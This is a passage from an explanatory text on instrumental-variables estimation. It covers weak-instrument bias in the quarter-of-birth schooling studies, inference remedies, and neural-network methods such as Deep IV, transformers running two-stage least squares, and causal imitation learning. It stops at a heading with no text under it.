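Agreement among the instruments is limited evidence that they are valid, because they would also agree if they were all biased by the same amount. That could easily happen here, since all 30 instruments are based on season of birth. If winter births are more common in poorer families in every year, each comparison has a similar bias. Weak instruments also make disagreement harder to detect, because their estimates are noisy and the test can rarely tell them apart. With one instrument for one treatment, there is no second estimate to compare.

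### Estimates from random birthdays

For men born in the 1930s, with controls for birth year, race, region and similar characteristics, two-stage least squares gave a return of 0.081, against 0.063 from ordinary regression. School-entry rules differ between states, so Angrist and Krueger also let the seasonal pattern vary by state of birth, giving 180 instruments. The estimate rose to 0.083, and its standard error fell from 0.016 to about 0.009. They concluded that ordinary regression has little bias, and that any bias is probably downwards.

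Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, reproduced these estimates and then, at Alan Krueger's suggestion, gave every man a randomly generated quarter of birth. They repeated this 500 times for each specification. A random quarter cannot affect schooling, so these instruments carry no information about the effect of schooling on earnings. With the full set of instruments by year and state, the estimates nevertheless averaged 0.060 and their standard errors averaged 0.015. A typical result would therefore have looked like a solid finding, four standard errors from zero and close to the ordinary regression estimate.

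The first-stage F statistic measures how much better the instruments predict the treatment than chance would, and a low value is a warning sign. Useless instruments give an F of about 1 on average, and in the random runs it was always near 1. The table gives F for the real quarters of birth. The ordinary regression estimate is 0.063 in every row.

| Instruments | Age controls | Estimate (standard error) | First-stage F |
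|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (quarter) | age and its square | 0.142 (0.033) | 13.5 |
| 30 (quarter by year) | birth year | 0.081 (0.016) | 4.7 |
| 28 (quarter by year) | birth year, age and its square | 0.060 (0.029) | 1.6 |
| 180 (adding quarter by state) | birth year | 0.083 (0.009) | 2.4 |
| 178 (adding quarter by state) | birth year, age and its square | 0.081 (0.011) | 1.9 |

The F statistic falls because most of the added instruments explain almost nothing. F is roughly the sample size times the share of the remaining variation in schooling that the instruments explain, divided by the number of instruments. Going from 3 to 28 instruments raised that share only from 0.012 to 0.014 percent, while the divisor rose more than ninefold. The row with the highest F also has the estimate furthest from the ordinary regression estimate, although its standard error is large and its age controls differ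 from those in some other rows.

### Why many weak instruments lead back to ordinary regression

The first stage estimates its coefficients from a sample, and in any sample each instrument is slightly correlated with the hidden factors by chance. Least squares treats this chance correlation as a real effect on the treatment, so the predicted treatment contains a little of the confounding that the instruments were meant to remove. Each extra instrument adds more. With as many instruments as people, the first stage predicts everyone's schooling perfectly, and the second stage is the same as an ordinary regression of earnings on schooling.

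The size of the bias takes only a few lines to work out. Leave out the covariates and write the first stage as x = Zπ + v, with K instruments. The error in the estimate is

β̂ − β = x′Pu / x′Px

On top, x′Pu equals π′Z′u + v′Pu. The first term averages zero if the instruments are valid. The second averages Kσ_uv, where σ_uv is the covariance between the hidden factors and the first-stage error, because P keeps K directions of the data and each contributes one σ_uv. The bottom averages π′Z′Zπ + Kσ_v², where σ_v² is the variance of the first-stage error. The bias is therefore roughly

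Kσ_uv / (π′Z′Zπ + Kσ_v²)

Weak instruments explain little of the treatment, so the bias of ordinary regression is about σ_uv/σ_v². Dividing one bias by the other gives

1 / (1 + π′Z′Zπ/(Kσ_v²))

The denominator is approximately the average first-stage F over repeated samples, so two-stage least squares keeps roughly 1/F of the bias of ordinary regression. This is approximate because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, but Bound and colleagues obtain similar values from exact calculations with normally distributed errors. About a fifth of the bias remains with an F of 4.7, and about half remains with the F of 1.9 in the last row of the table.

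This undermines the most striking result of the 1991 study. Close instrumental and ordinary estimates would normally suggest that ordinary regression has little bias, but weak instruments produce the same closeness however large that bias is. The large sample does not prevent this, because the problem depends on the F statistic, which can be below 2 even with a third of a million men.

The criticism applies much less to the simple comparison of first-quarter births with everyone else, because most of the weak-instrument problem came from splitting one fairly strong instrument into 180 pieces. For men born in the 1930s, the first-stage difference of 0.109 years of schooling has a standard error of 0.013, which gives an F-statistic of about 68. The comparison's estimate of 0.102 is above the ordinary regression estimate, so bias towards ordinary regression cannot explain the difference.

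### How strong is strong enough?

Researchers commonly trust two-stage least squares if the first-stage F exceeds 10, a rule that econometricians Douglas Staiger and James Stock proposed in 1997. With many instruments, the share of the ordinary least squares bias that remains is roughly 1/F, or about a tenth when F is 10. The rule is less adequate for the standard errors. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (Keane and Neal, 2021) explains that with one instrument, an F above 16.4 ensures only that a nominal 5 percent test rejects a true hypothesis at most 10 percent of the time.

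Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022) showed in *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV* that, with one instrument, the usual 95 percent interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is reliable for any degree of confounding only if F exceeds 104.7. Estimates with a lower F can still be used if the standard error is multiplied by a factor from their table, a correction called the tF adjustment. The factor is 1.75 at an F of 10, falls to 1 at 104.7, and grows without limit as F drops towards 3.84.

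Lee and colleagues also checked 61 papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a single instrument. Among the results that passed the rule of 10 and looked significant at the 5 percent level, about a quarter lost significance after the adjustment. The adjustment increases the standard error by only about 5 percent for the first-quarter comparison among men born in the 1930s, which has an F of about 68.

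An older solution, the Anderson–Rubin test of 1949, avoids the problem altogether. It takes a proposed value β₀ of the effect and checks whether Y − β₀X is related to the instrument. If β₀ is the true effect and the instrument is valid, subtracting β₀X leaves only the hidden factors, which the instrument should not predict. In the four-row example, Y − 2X equals 3U and has no relation to Z, while Y − 4.4X falls by 2.4 when Z rises from 0 to 1. The values of β₀ that the test does not reject form a confidence interval.

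In terms of the estimated reduced form g and first stage p, the test statistic for one instrument is

t = (g − β₀p) / √(Var(g) − 2β₀Cov(g, p) + β₀²Var(p))

The Anderson–Rubin test does not divide by the first stage, so a weak instrument does not distort it. When the hypothesized return β₀ is zero, it becomes the ordinary t-test of the reduced form. Among men born in the 1930s, the wage gap between first-quarter births and the others is about four standard errors from zero, so the test rejects a zero return, provided the instrument is valid. When the first-stage F is below about 3.84, the 95 percent Anderson–Rubin interval has infinite length, which correctly reflects how little information the instrument provides. Lee and colleagues found the test reported for fewer than 3 percent of the results in the papers they examined.

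Researchers still dispute whether the Anderson-Rubin test should be routine. Keane and Neal argue that it should replace the t-test even with strong instruments. If hidden factors raise both treatment and outcome, and the instrument happens to be positively correlated with them in the sample, the estimate moves towards that of ordinary regression. This correlation also makes the first stage look stronger, which shrinks the standard error, so the estimate looks most precise when the hidden factors distort it most. As a result, false positives are mostly in the direction of ordinary regression's bias, and true effects in the opposite direction are hard to detect. Keane and Neal found that this asymmetry disappears only when the first-stage F is in the thousands. They also argue that, for the return to education, F should be at least 50 before a researcher can be confident that instruments will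 do better than ordinary regression.

Angrist and Kolesár (2024), in *One instrument to rule them all*, think the alarm is excessive for studies with a single instrument. If that instrument is weak, the estimate is biased but also very imprecise, and the standard error grows accordingly. With 180 instruments, the standard error stays small despite the bias. The distortion also depends on the severity of the confounding, measured by ρ, the correlation between the hidden factors in the outcome and the first-stage error. The threshold of 104.7 protects against the worst case, in which ρ is 1 or −1. If ρ is between −0.76 and 0.76, a nominal 5 percent test rejects a true hypothesis at most 10 percent of the time, however weak the instrument. If ρ is between −0.565 and 0.565, the maximum falls to 5 percent.

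To find out what values of ρ are realistic, Angrist and Kolesár re-estimated three well-known studies. For quarter of birth ρ was 0.04 in the older cohort and −0.18 in the younger one, and in none of the three did it exceed 0.47 in size. They also derived a rough limit from

ρ ≈ (spread of the treatment / spread of the outcome) × (ordinary estimate − true effect)

For schooling, the ratio of the spreads is about 5. If the true return lies between zero and twice the ordinary estimate of 0.08, ρ cannot be much larger than 0.4 in absolute value. That assumption about the true return is modest, but the argument depends on it. If the true return were three times the ordinary estimate, ρ would be about −0.8 and the usual interval would be unreliable.

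Angrist and Kolesár accept that false rejections mostly lie on one side, but reply that a confidence interval is only meant to contain the truth 95 percent of the time overall. That is a fair defence of the interval, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether a programme works when participants would have done well without it, since most false findings then favour the programme. Extra protection also makes the interval longer. At an F of 16, an Anderson–Rubin interval is 15 to 32 percent longer than the usual one, and a tF interval is 42 percent longer.

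They are more clearly right that researchers should not throw out results with an F below 10. By chance, a weak instrument looks strong in some samples, and these tend to be the samples in which it is most correlated with the hidden factors. Keeping only those samples makes the typical estimate worse. Angrist and Kolesár show that it is better to keep the result whenever the first stage has the sign theory predicts, which roughly halves the median bias. For quarter of birth, that means checking that men born early in the year have less schooling.

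Other estimators reduce the overfitting directly. The jackknife version, for example, predicts each person's treatment from a first stage that leaves that person out, so their own hidden factors cannot affect the prediction. Keane and Neal compared several alternatives and found that some were better, but none performed adequately unless F was well above 10.

### Do families differ by season of birth?

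All of these remedies assume that the instrument is valid, and quarter of birth may not be. If it is related to the hidden factors, the weak first stage magnifies the error. Bound and colleagues compared this error with the bias of ordinary regression. Quarter of birth explains only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the variation in schooling, so its correlation with schooling is between about 0.010 and 0.014. Using it as an instrument therefore gives a larger error than ordinary regression if its correlation with the hidden factors is more than about 1 percent of the correlation between schooling and those factors.

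Angrist and Krueger had defended the instrument by citing research in which the seasonal pattern of births was nearly the same inside and outside marriage, and similar in towns and the countryside. They also found no relation between season of birth and earnings among college graduates, whose schooling the attendance laws could not have prolonged. That check is reasonable, but it may miss bias from family background. If winter births are more common in poor families, that bias should be greatest among sons who never reached college.

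Bound and colleagues estimated how much family income could contribute to the earnings gap between men born in different quarters. In the 1980 census, children under four who were born in the first quarter lived in families with about 2.4 percent less income per head than other children. Studies of fathers and sons suggested that at least 40 percent of a difference in income passes to the next generation, so men born in the first quarter should earn about 0.95 percent less for that reason alone. The actual gap among men born in the 1930s was 1.1 percent. The calculation applies a pattern from the late 1970s to men born four decades earlier, though Bound and colleagues argue that seasonal differences used to be larger. In *On the Validity of Season of Birth as an Instrument* (1996), Bound and Jaeger found the link between birth quarter and earnings too strong for attendance laws alone to explain.

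In *Season of Birth and Later Outcomes* (2008), Buckles and Hungerman found that women who give birth in winter are more likely to be teenagers and less likely to be married or to have finished high school. Family background explains nearly half of the relation between season of birth and adult outcomes. In the 2013 published version, they add that the seasonal pattern comes from women who were trying to conceive and is absent among unwanted births. Season of birth is therefore partly a result of family decisions, which makes it a poor substitute for random assignment.

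This changes the estimate only if family background explains a different share of the wage gap than of the schooling gap, since the estimate is the ratio of the two. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) maintain that allowing for mothers' characteristics does not overturn the 1991 conclusions. The figures from Bound and colleagues suggest otherwise, attributing to family income about 0.03 years of the 0.109-year schooling gap but 0.95 of the 1.1 percentage points of the wage gap. Subtracting these leaves a wage gap of roughly 0.16 percent and a schooling gap of 0.08 years, which implies a return of about 2 percent a year instead of 10. An Anderson–Rubin interval would not reveal the error, because it is built on the assumption that the instrument is related to the outcome only through schooling.

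## Neural networks in place of the two regressions

Two-stage least squares fits a straight line, so it assumes that each extra unit of treatment has the same effect. The effect often varies. For example, the last year of high school, which brings a diploma, may raise earnings more than the year before it. *Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) replaced the two regressions with two neural networks, functions that can take almost any shape, so the researcher need not choose the shape in advance.

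Hartford and colleagues use the example of an airline that wants to know how its prices affect its sales. Fares rise as planes fill up, so high prices go with high sales, and a model fitted only to this pattern may predict that raising fares would increase sales. The airline can adjust for holidays, but not for a conference it doesn't know about, which fills planes and pushes up fares. The instrument is the cost of fuel, which Hartford and colleagues assume affects sales only through fares. That is debatable, since expensive oil also makes driving more expensive and may lead some drivers to fly instead.

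### One equation for an unknown curve

Write the outcome as

Y = f(X) + U

where f is an unknown function. Suppose that the hidden factors U average zero at every value of the instrument. Averaging both sides over the observations that share a value of Z then removes U:

E[Y | Z] = E[f(X) | Z]

The left side is the average sales at each fuel cost. The right side is the unknown curve f, averaged over the fares the airline charges at that fuel cost. The data give the average sales and the distribution of fares, so f is the only unknown. Both averages are also conditioned on observed covariates such as the date. When f(X) = βX, the equation becomes E[Y | Z] = β E[X | Z], which two-stage least squares solves.

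The Wald ratio requires only zero covariance between Z and U, whereas this equation requires the average of U to be the same at every value of Z. A lottery guarantees this stronger condition for any factor the lottery does not affect, but when the instrument is fuel costs, researchers have to argue that the condition holds.

The instrument may give too few equations to determine f. A fuel cost with only two values gives two averages, which can determine a straight line but not a curve. The econometricians Newey and Powell worked out the conditions in 2003. They require the distribution of X to vary enough with Z that only one f fits, a requirement they call completeness.

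Even when only one function fits, the solution is unstable, because averaging smooths out detail that the solver then has to restore. Suppose that X = Z + V, where V is standard normal noise, and add a wave, sin(3X), to the true f. The wave is 1 unit high, but averaging over V shrinks it to e^(−4.5), or about 0.011. A sampling error of one hundredth in the averages could therefore lead the solver to the wrong curve. For sin(5X), the averaged height is below four millionths. The researcher has to rule out very wiggly curves beforehand, so the answer depends partly on how they do so.

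### Why a prediction cannot go straight into a curve

An obvious shortcut is to predict X from Z, as before, and then fit a curve for Y against those predictions. Suppose, for example, that f(X) = X² and that a hidden factor V is −1 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of Z. Let X = Z + ZV, so that X is either 0 or 2Z, and let Y = X² + 3V.

| Z | Possible X | Average X | Square of the average | Average of X² | Average Y |
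|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The predicted treatment is the average X. Between the two rows its square rises by 3 while the average outcome rises by 6, so the shortcut gives a coefficient of 2 on X², twice the true value. A neural network given only the predictions would make the same mistake and learn that a treatment of 2 produces an outcome of 8 instead of 4. The average of X² rises by 6, so using it instead gives the right coefficient, 6/6 = 1.

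The average of X² exceeds the square of the average of X by the variance of X, and here that variance grows with Z. A constant variance would only shift the intercept if f were a square, but it would still distort a cube, because the average of X³ contains an extra term, three times the variance times the prediction. The average of f(X) always equals f at the average only when f is a straight line, which is why two-stage least squares can safely use predictions. Econometricians call the shortcut of putting predictions into a nonlinear f the forbidden regression.

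The classical remedy treats X² as a second treatment with its own first stage, perhaps using Z² as a second instrument. This works if the researcher knows the curve is quadratic. A more general version, sieve estimation, uses a long list of fixed functions, such as powers or splines, and predicts each one from the instruments. Hartford and colleagues point out that the number of parameters grows with the square of the list's length, so the approach becomes impractical with more than a handful of inputs.

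### The two networks of Deep IV

The first network takes the instrument and the covariates and returns a probability distribution for the treatment. If the treatment has a few possible values, the network gives a probability for each. If it is continuous, the network gives the weights, centres and widths of a mixture of bell curves.

The second network, g, stands in for f. Its training minimises the average over the data of

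[Y − E g(X̃)]²

where X̃ is a treatment value drawn from the distribution that the first network gives for that row, and E averages over such draws. In the table's first row, the first network would learn that 0 and 2 are equally likely, and the second would look for a curve with (g(0) + g(2))/2 = 2. The true curve passes, since (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The observed treatment of each row trains the first network but never reaches the second.

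Training a network uses the gradient of its loss, which here is the product of two averages, one of Y − g(X̃) and one of the slope of g with respect to its parameters. Each average is estimated from a few random draws. Using the same draws for both would estimate the average of the product, which differs from the product of the averages whenever the two quantities are correlated. Hartford and colleagues therefore use two independent sets of draws.

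They also offer a loss that takes less computation, [Y − g(X̃)]², which uses a single draw. On average it equals the proper loss plus the variance of g(X̃) at a given Z, so it penalises g for responding to variation in the treatment that the instrument does not explain. They liken this to data augmentation, in which a model trains on randomly altered copies of each example with the same label, and they say they have no guarantee that minimising this loss leads to the right curve.

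In a linear model with unlimited data, the single-draw loss gives the true slope multiplied by the share of the treatment's variance that the instrument explains. In the four-row example from the first section, that share is 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, so the estimated slope is 0.4 instead of 2. With an instrument as weak as quarter of birth, the estimate would be practically zero.

Deep IV tunes both networks on data held out from training, which partly protects it from weak instruments. If the first network memorised its training rows, it would return each row's own treatment, and the second would then fit the confounded pattern. Memorising raises the loss on held-out data, so tuning discourages it. With a useless instrument, the best first network predicts the same treatment distribution for everybody, and the second then finds no effect. Two-stage least squares with random birthdays instead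 returned roughly the ordinary regression estimate. Finding no effect is the safer failure, but a reader who does not check the first stage could mistake it for evidence that the treatment does nothing. The held-out loss is useful for comparing networks but does not measure how far any of them is from the truth.

Deep IV allows the effect to vary with people's recorded characteristics but not with the hidden factors, because U is added to f(X). Conference travellers whose employers pay may care less about the fare than other passengers. If so, the effect of price depends on the conference, which is a hidden factor, and the equation that Deep IV solves does not hold.

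### Simulated fares and real advertisements

Hartford and colleagues simulated an airline with seven types of customer, whose sensitivity to price changed over the year along a complicated curve. They varied the correlation between the price and the hidden factors from 0.1 to 0.9 and the training data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, with 40 random samples for each setting. They compared each method's predictions with the true sales curve over a fixed grid of prices.

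Deep IV was the most accurate method throughout and improved with more data. Two-stage least squares corrected for the hidden factors but did not improve with more data, because it could only fit a straight line. An ordinary neural network was far worse than either, even when the hidden correlation was low. The grid included fares that the airline rarely charged in a given season, and the network had learned little about them.

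In a harder version, a picture of a handwritten digit replaced the label for customer type, so the networks had to work out from pixels which customers behaved alike. With 20,000 examples, Deep IV had an average squared error of 0.32. The same architecture had an error of 0.20 when trained on a simulated experiment with random prices, and the difference is a fair measure of the error that hidden confounding still caused.

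The error of 0.32 came from the single-draw loss. The proper loss had larger errors, 0.48 with two draws and 0.39 with sixteen, though the difference with sixteen draws was not statistically significant. The simulation favored the single-draw loss because, by its formulas, fuel cost explained over four fifths of the price variation within a season for most of the year, so the flattening would have been slight. Few instruments in economics are nearly that strong.

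The real application was to advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The treatment was an advertisement's position on the page, and the outcome was whether the user clicked on it. What the user wants is a hidden confounder, since someone who searches for "Coke" is likely to click on Coke's advertisement, which is also likely to be in the top position. Bing had run experiments that randomly assigned pairs of advertiser and query to different scoring algorithms, which changed the advertisements' positions. The instrument was the identity of the experiment.

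A naive regression on more than 20 million observations estimated that moving an advertisement from first to second place cuts its click rate by 70 percent. Deep IV estimated a drop of 12 percent. The true effect is unknown, but Deep IV's results broadly agreed with an earlier study by Goldman and Rao, who had built their instruments and sorted the queries into categories by hand. Both studies found that position matters more to little-known websites when people search for the advertiser's own brand. The exclusion assumption is open to some doubt, because a new scoring algorithm also changes which rival advertisements appear alongside.

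The published paper left the uncertainty of such estimates to future work. The earlier preprint, *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), had proposed two kinds of interval. One holds back part of the data and runs a linear instrumental regression on the outputs of the second network's last layer, which ignores the uncertainty in the networks. The other repeatedly switches off random parts of the networks, and its width depends on how often the researcher chooses to switch them off.

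### Estimators without a distribution

Estimating a whole distribution is difficult when the treatment has many dimensions, and later methods avoid it. Kernel methods, such as the one Rahul Singh and colleagues published in 2019, compute the curve's value at any point from that point's similarity to the observed data points. Both stages then become penalised linear regressions with exact solutions, but the researcher must choose the similarity measure beforehand.

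If f is correct, the residual Y − f(X) is uncorrelated with every function of the instrument Z. Adversarial methods use this fact to train one network to represent f and a second to find a function of Z that still predicts the residual, continuing until the second network can no longer find one. Learned-feature methods keep the form of two-stage least squares but use neural networks to learn the functions of X and Z that enter the regressions, instead of requiring researchers to specify them.

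*Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods alongside control functions, a different family that keeps the actual treatment in the second stage and adds the first-stage residual as an extra variable to stand in for the hidden factor. In the four-row example, the residual X − Z is exactly U, so regressing Y on X and the residual gives the true coefficients, 2 and 3. Control functions can be more precise than two-stage least squares, but they fail if the residual is related to the outcome differently than the model assumes.

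### Bias from machine-learned first stages

Machine learning can also be used only for the first stage, which predicts the treatment, while the second stage stays linear. Lennon, Rubin and Waddell (2025), in *Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS*, showed that this can be worse than using no instrument at all. They ran each method on 1,000 simulated data sets in which the true effect was 1 and every instrument was valid.

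| First stage | 7 strong instruments | 100 instruments, three designs |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary regression of Y on X) | 1.04 | 1.22 to 1.34 |
| Linear regression | 1.00 | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| Linear regression after automatic selection of instruments | 1.00 | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Jackknife | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.11 to 1.22 |
| Boosted trees | 1.01 | 1.12 to 1.26 |
| Random forest | 1.07 | 1.32 to 1.56 |

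To explain the results, they split the error of the estimate into parts. If X̂ is the predicted treatment and e = X − X̂ is the prediction error, then

estimate − β = [β Cov(X̂, e) + Cov(X̂, U)] / Var(X̂)

Least squares makes the covariance between the prediction and its error exactly zero. Random forests and similar methods shrink their predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting, so high predictions tend to be too low and the error is correlated with the prediction. Flexible methods can also fit some of the hidden variation in the treatment, which makes the prediction correlate with U, much as 180 weak instruments did for schooling. Because the shrunken predictions vary less, the formula divides by a smaller number, which magnifies the resulting errors in the estimate.

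For the random forest with seven strong instruments, the two covariances were 1.08 and 0.62 and the variance was 24.0. The bias is therefore (1.08 + 0.62)/24.0, or about 0.07, nearly twice that of ordinary regression. This bias arose even though Lennon and colleagues had tuned the machine-learning methods by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fitting. The neural networks' estimates fell into two clusters, and the less biased one came from runs in which tuning had chosen a network with no hidden layers, which is a linear regression.

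One remedy is to use the machine's prediction of the treatment as an instrument in an ordinary two-stage regression, rather than as a replacement for the treatment. The researcher can also predict each row with a model fitted without that row, as the jackknife does. Both steps help, but the instrument is now an arbitrary function of Z. The hidden factors must therefore be unrelated to every threshold, kink and interaction that the algorithm might find, whereas a linear first stage only requires them to be uncorrelated with Z itself. Lennon and colleagues regard the stronger condition as much harder to defend. If Z is randomised, it is already independent of the hidden factors, but a direct effect of Z on the outcome could now bias the estimate whatever its shape.

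They did not test Deep IV. It avoids the forbidden regression by averaging over the predicted distribution of the treatment, but a first network that had partly memorised its training rows would still pass variation from the unobserved confounders to the second.

### Treatments too large for the instruments

Sometimes the treatment is a whole document or image. A hospital may want to know which features of a patient's care affect recovery but have only a few instruments, such as how crowded the wards were. Researchers usually compress the treatment into a few numbers and run two-stage least squares on those. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) showed that this compression can violate the exclusion condition even when the instrument is valid for the full treatment.

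Suppose care has two features, A and B, and each raises the outcome by 1 per unit. Crowding, the instrument, raises A by 0.1 and B by 1. If A varies much more from patient to patient, a standard compression to one number will keep A and drop B. Dividing crowding's effect on the outcome, 1.1, by its effect on A, 0.1, then gives an estimated effect of 11 for A instead of 1. The estimate is too large because crowding also affects the outcome through B, which the compressed treatment leaves out.

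Lin and colleagues use the instruments to choose how to compress the treatment. In the linear version, they regress every feature of the treatment on the instruments and keep only the directions in which the instruments change the treatment. For more complicated data, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. They add penalties that force part of the code to follow the instruments and the rest to be independent of them.

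The methods were judged by shifting the treatment in the direction that the estimate predicted would improve the outcome, then measuring how much the true outcome improved. On simulated data with quadratic relations, standard compression (principal components) gained 0.05 to 0.13 across three designs, the linear instrument-guided version about 3.5, and the full autoencoder 4.9 to 6.5. The gains varied widely between runs. On linear data with independent normal noise, standard compression did about as well as instrument-guided compression.

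A test with coloured digits explains the difference. The outcome was the brightness of the colour, which the instruments influenced. An ordinary autoencoder used its code mostly for the digit's shape. Its altered images were 0.41 darker than the originals, barely different from its plain reconstructions, which were 0.47 darker. The instrument-guided autoencoder made images 1.05 brighter.

### A transformer that runs the estimator

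All these methods fit new networks to each data set. A network could instead learn the estimator itself, then apply it to a new data set without further training. Liang, Balasubramanian and Lai (2025), in *Transformers Handle Endogeneity in In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can carry out two-stage least squares this way.

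Their proof rests on a version of the estimator that proceeds by small corrections. Let Θ be the current guess at the first-stage coefficients and β the current guess at the effect. Each step updates both:

Θ ← Θ − ηZ′(ZΘ − X)

β ← β − αΘ′Z′(ZΘβ − Y)

The first update adjusts Θ to better predict the treatment. The second adjusts β to better predict the outcome from Θ's current prediction of the treatment. The constants η and α set the step sizes.

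In the four-row example, subtracting the averages gives Z′Z = 1, Z′X = 1 and Z′Y = 2, so the updates are Θ ← Θ − η(Θ − 1) and β ← β − αΘ(Θβ − 2). If Θ and β start at zero and η and α are both 0.5, β is 0 after the first step, then 0.5, 1.11, 1.56, 1.81, 1.93 and 1.98. It converges to the Wald ratio of 2, whereas the ordinary regression slope is 4.4.

Liang and colleagues proved that, if the steps are small enough, the distance from the two-stage least squares estimate shrinks in proportion to Λᵗ after t steps, for some Λ below 1. Each tenfold reduction in that distance therefore takes a fixed number of extra steps, though for a given step size that number grows as the instruments weaken. The second stage can start before the first finishes.

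Each update is a sum over the rows of the table. A transformer's attention layers compute such sums, because each position in the input receives a weighted total from all the others. In the construction, each position holds one row of data and working copies of Θ, β and that row's predicted treatment. One attention layer recalculates the predicted treatments, and the next updates Θ and β. These two layers perform one step, and because every step is the same, the transformer can reuse them for as many steps as needed.

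The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer of ten identical blocks on simulated tables with 50 rows, 5 treatments and 10 instruments. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 64 tables each, and the transformer had to predict the outcome for one extra row per table. That row had no hidden confounder, so the transformer was in effect learning from the results of an intervention. If the extra row had been confounded like the rest, the best prediction would have used the confounded slope, just as 4.4 predicts better than 2 in the four-row example.

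To read off the estimated effects, they changed each treatment in the extra row slightly and recorded how the prediction moved. With 20 to 50 rows, the transformer came close to two-stage least squares, and both beat ordinary regression. It then did better than two-stage least squares in three harder tests:

- when the instruments were weak;
- when the treatment depended on the squares of the instruments;
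- when there were only 3 instruments for 5 treatments.

These results need care because the last two tests give two-stage least squares almost no usable information. A normal variable with mean zero is uncorrelated with its own square, so a linear first stage finds no relation. Three instruments are too few to identify the effects of five treatments, whatever the estimator. The transformer's advantage probably comes from its training, where the true effects were always drawn from a standard normal distribution, so moderate guesses were usually close. Liang and colleagues suspect that it approximates the best predictor for those simulated problems more closely than two-stage least squares does. Moderate guesses reduce the average error on those problems, but they would mislead somebody studying a large effect.

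The experiment is very weak evidence about language models trained on ordinary text. This transformer received numbers in a fixed layout and about 19 million practice problems, each with an unconfounded answer. Ordinary text contains no such answers, because the next word depends on the same hidden factors as the words before it. A language model that can run code can call a standard routine for two-stage least squares, but then the routine computes the estimate.

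### Causal foundation models

Causal foundation models use the same approach with much more varied simulations. Developers train a transformer once on a huge number of simulated data sets with known true effects, and users then apply it to real tables without retraining. According to *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), only one of the first three openly released models aims to handle instruments. It is CausalFM, from *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025).

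A competing model, CausalPFN, assumes that the user has measured every confounder. Another, Do-PFN, is a single model trained on many kinds of causal problem without information about which assumptions hold. Ma and colleagues argue that its estimates may therefore never converge to the true effect, however much data the user supplies, because the same data can be consistent with several effects.

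An instrument alone does not remove that ambiguity. Stith and colleagues note that without further assumptions it usually narrows the effect only to a range. CausalFM gets a single answer by assuming, as Deep IV does, that the hidden factors add to the outcome separately from the treatment's effect. Under this assumption, the treatment has the same effect on everyone with the same recorded characteristics, whether or not they are compliers.

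Ma and colleagues leave the user to decide whether a variable is a valid instrument. In the instrument setting, every simulated training data set contained a valid one, so CausalFM has not been trained to recognize an invalid one. Given an invalid instrument, it would probably return an estimate and an interval that look no different from those for a valid one.

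## Copying an expert's actions when hidden noise affects them

Imitation learning trains a model to act by copying recordings of an expert, such as a pilot or a driver. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a regression from each recorded state, such as a drone's position, to the expert's action. The state is the treatment and the action is the outcome, so a hidden factor that affects both of them biases what the model learns. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, showed that an earlier state from the same recording can serve as the instrument.

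In the main example, a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The recording contains the craft's position and its actual heading, but not the wind or the heading the pilot intended. A wind that pushed the craft left a moment ago is probably still pushing it left, so in the data a craft on the left tends to head further left. In similar wind, a model that copies this pattern will drift further off course than the pilot did.

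### Noise shared by neighbouring steps

Write sₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the recorded action. Let f be the expert's policy, the rule that gives the intended action in each state, and let uₜ be a fresh disturbance with an average of zero. Swamy and colleagues assume that each disturbance affects two consecutive actions:

aₜ = f(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = T(sₜ₋₁, f(sₜ₋₁) + uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)

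where T stands for the physics that turns a state and an action into the next state. The disturbance uₜ₋₁ appears in both the state sₜ and the action aₜ, which makes it the confounder.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the resulting error can be. Let s be the craft's distance from its intended line, which each action changes, so that sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁. The pilot corrects half of any deviation, so f(s) = −0.5s, and the disturbances have variance 1. Over a long flight, the position has variance 4 and its covariance with the shared disturbance is 1. Behavioural cloning therefore estimates a slope of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, so the model corrects only a quarter of each deviation. In the same wind, its position has variance 8, twice the pilot's.

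### Does the previous state qualify?

The proposed instrument is sₜ₋₁. Relevance is easy to establish because the craft's previous position affects its current one, and the recording contains both. In the one-dimensional case, their covariance is 3.

The state sₜ₋₁ is independent of the disturbances in the action aₜ because it came before them. It results from the action aₜ₋₂ and earlier ones, which contain the disturbances uₜ₋₂, uₜ₋₃ and so on. The only disturbances in aₜ are uₜ and uₜ₋₁, which had not yet occurred when the craft reached sₜ₋₁.

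Exclusion holds if the pilot responds only to the current state, but fails if the recorded state omits something the pilot uses. For example, if the recording contains position but not speed, a pilot who responds to speed is also responding to the previous position. *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022) describes how, more generally, memory in a series can connect an earlier value of the instrument to the outcome by a route that does not pass through the treatment.

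With all three conditions met, the Wald ratio is Cov(aₜ, sₜ₋₁)/Cov(sₜ, sₜ₋₁) = −1.5/3 = −0.5, the pilot's true correction.

Time order guarantees that later disturbances cannot have caused an earlier state, but independence also requires assuming that no disturbance from the wind lasts long enough to affect both sₜ₋₁ and aₜ. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, is therefore only partly right that the arrow of time provides this instrument automatically.

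### DoubIL and ResiduIL

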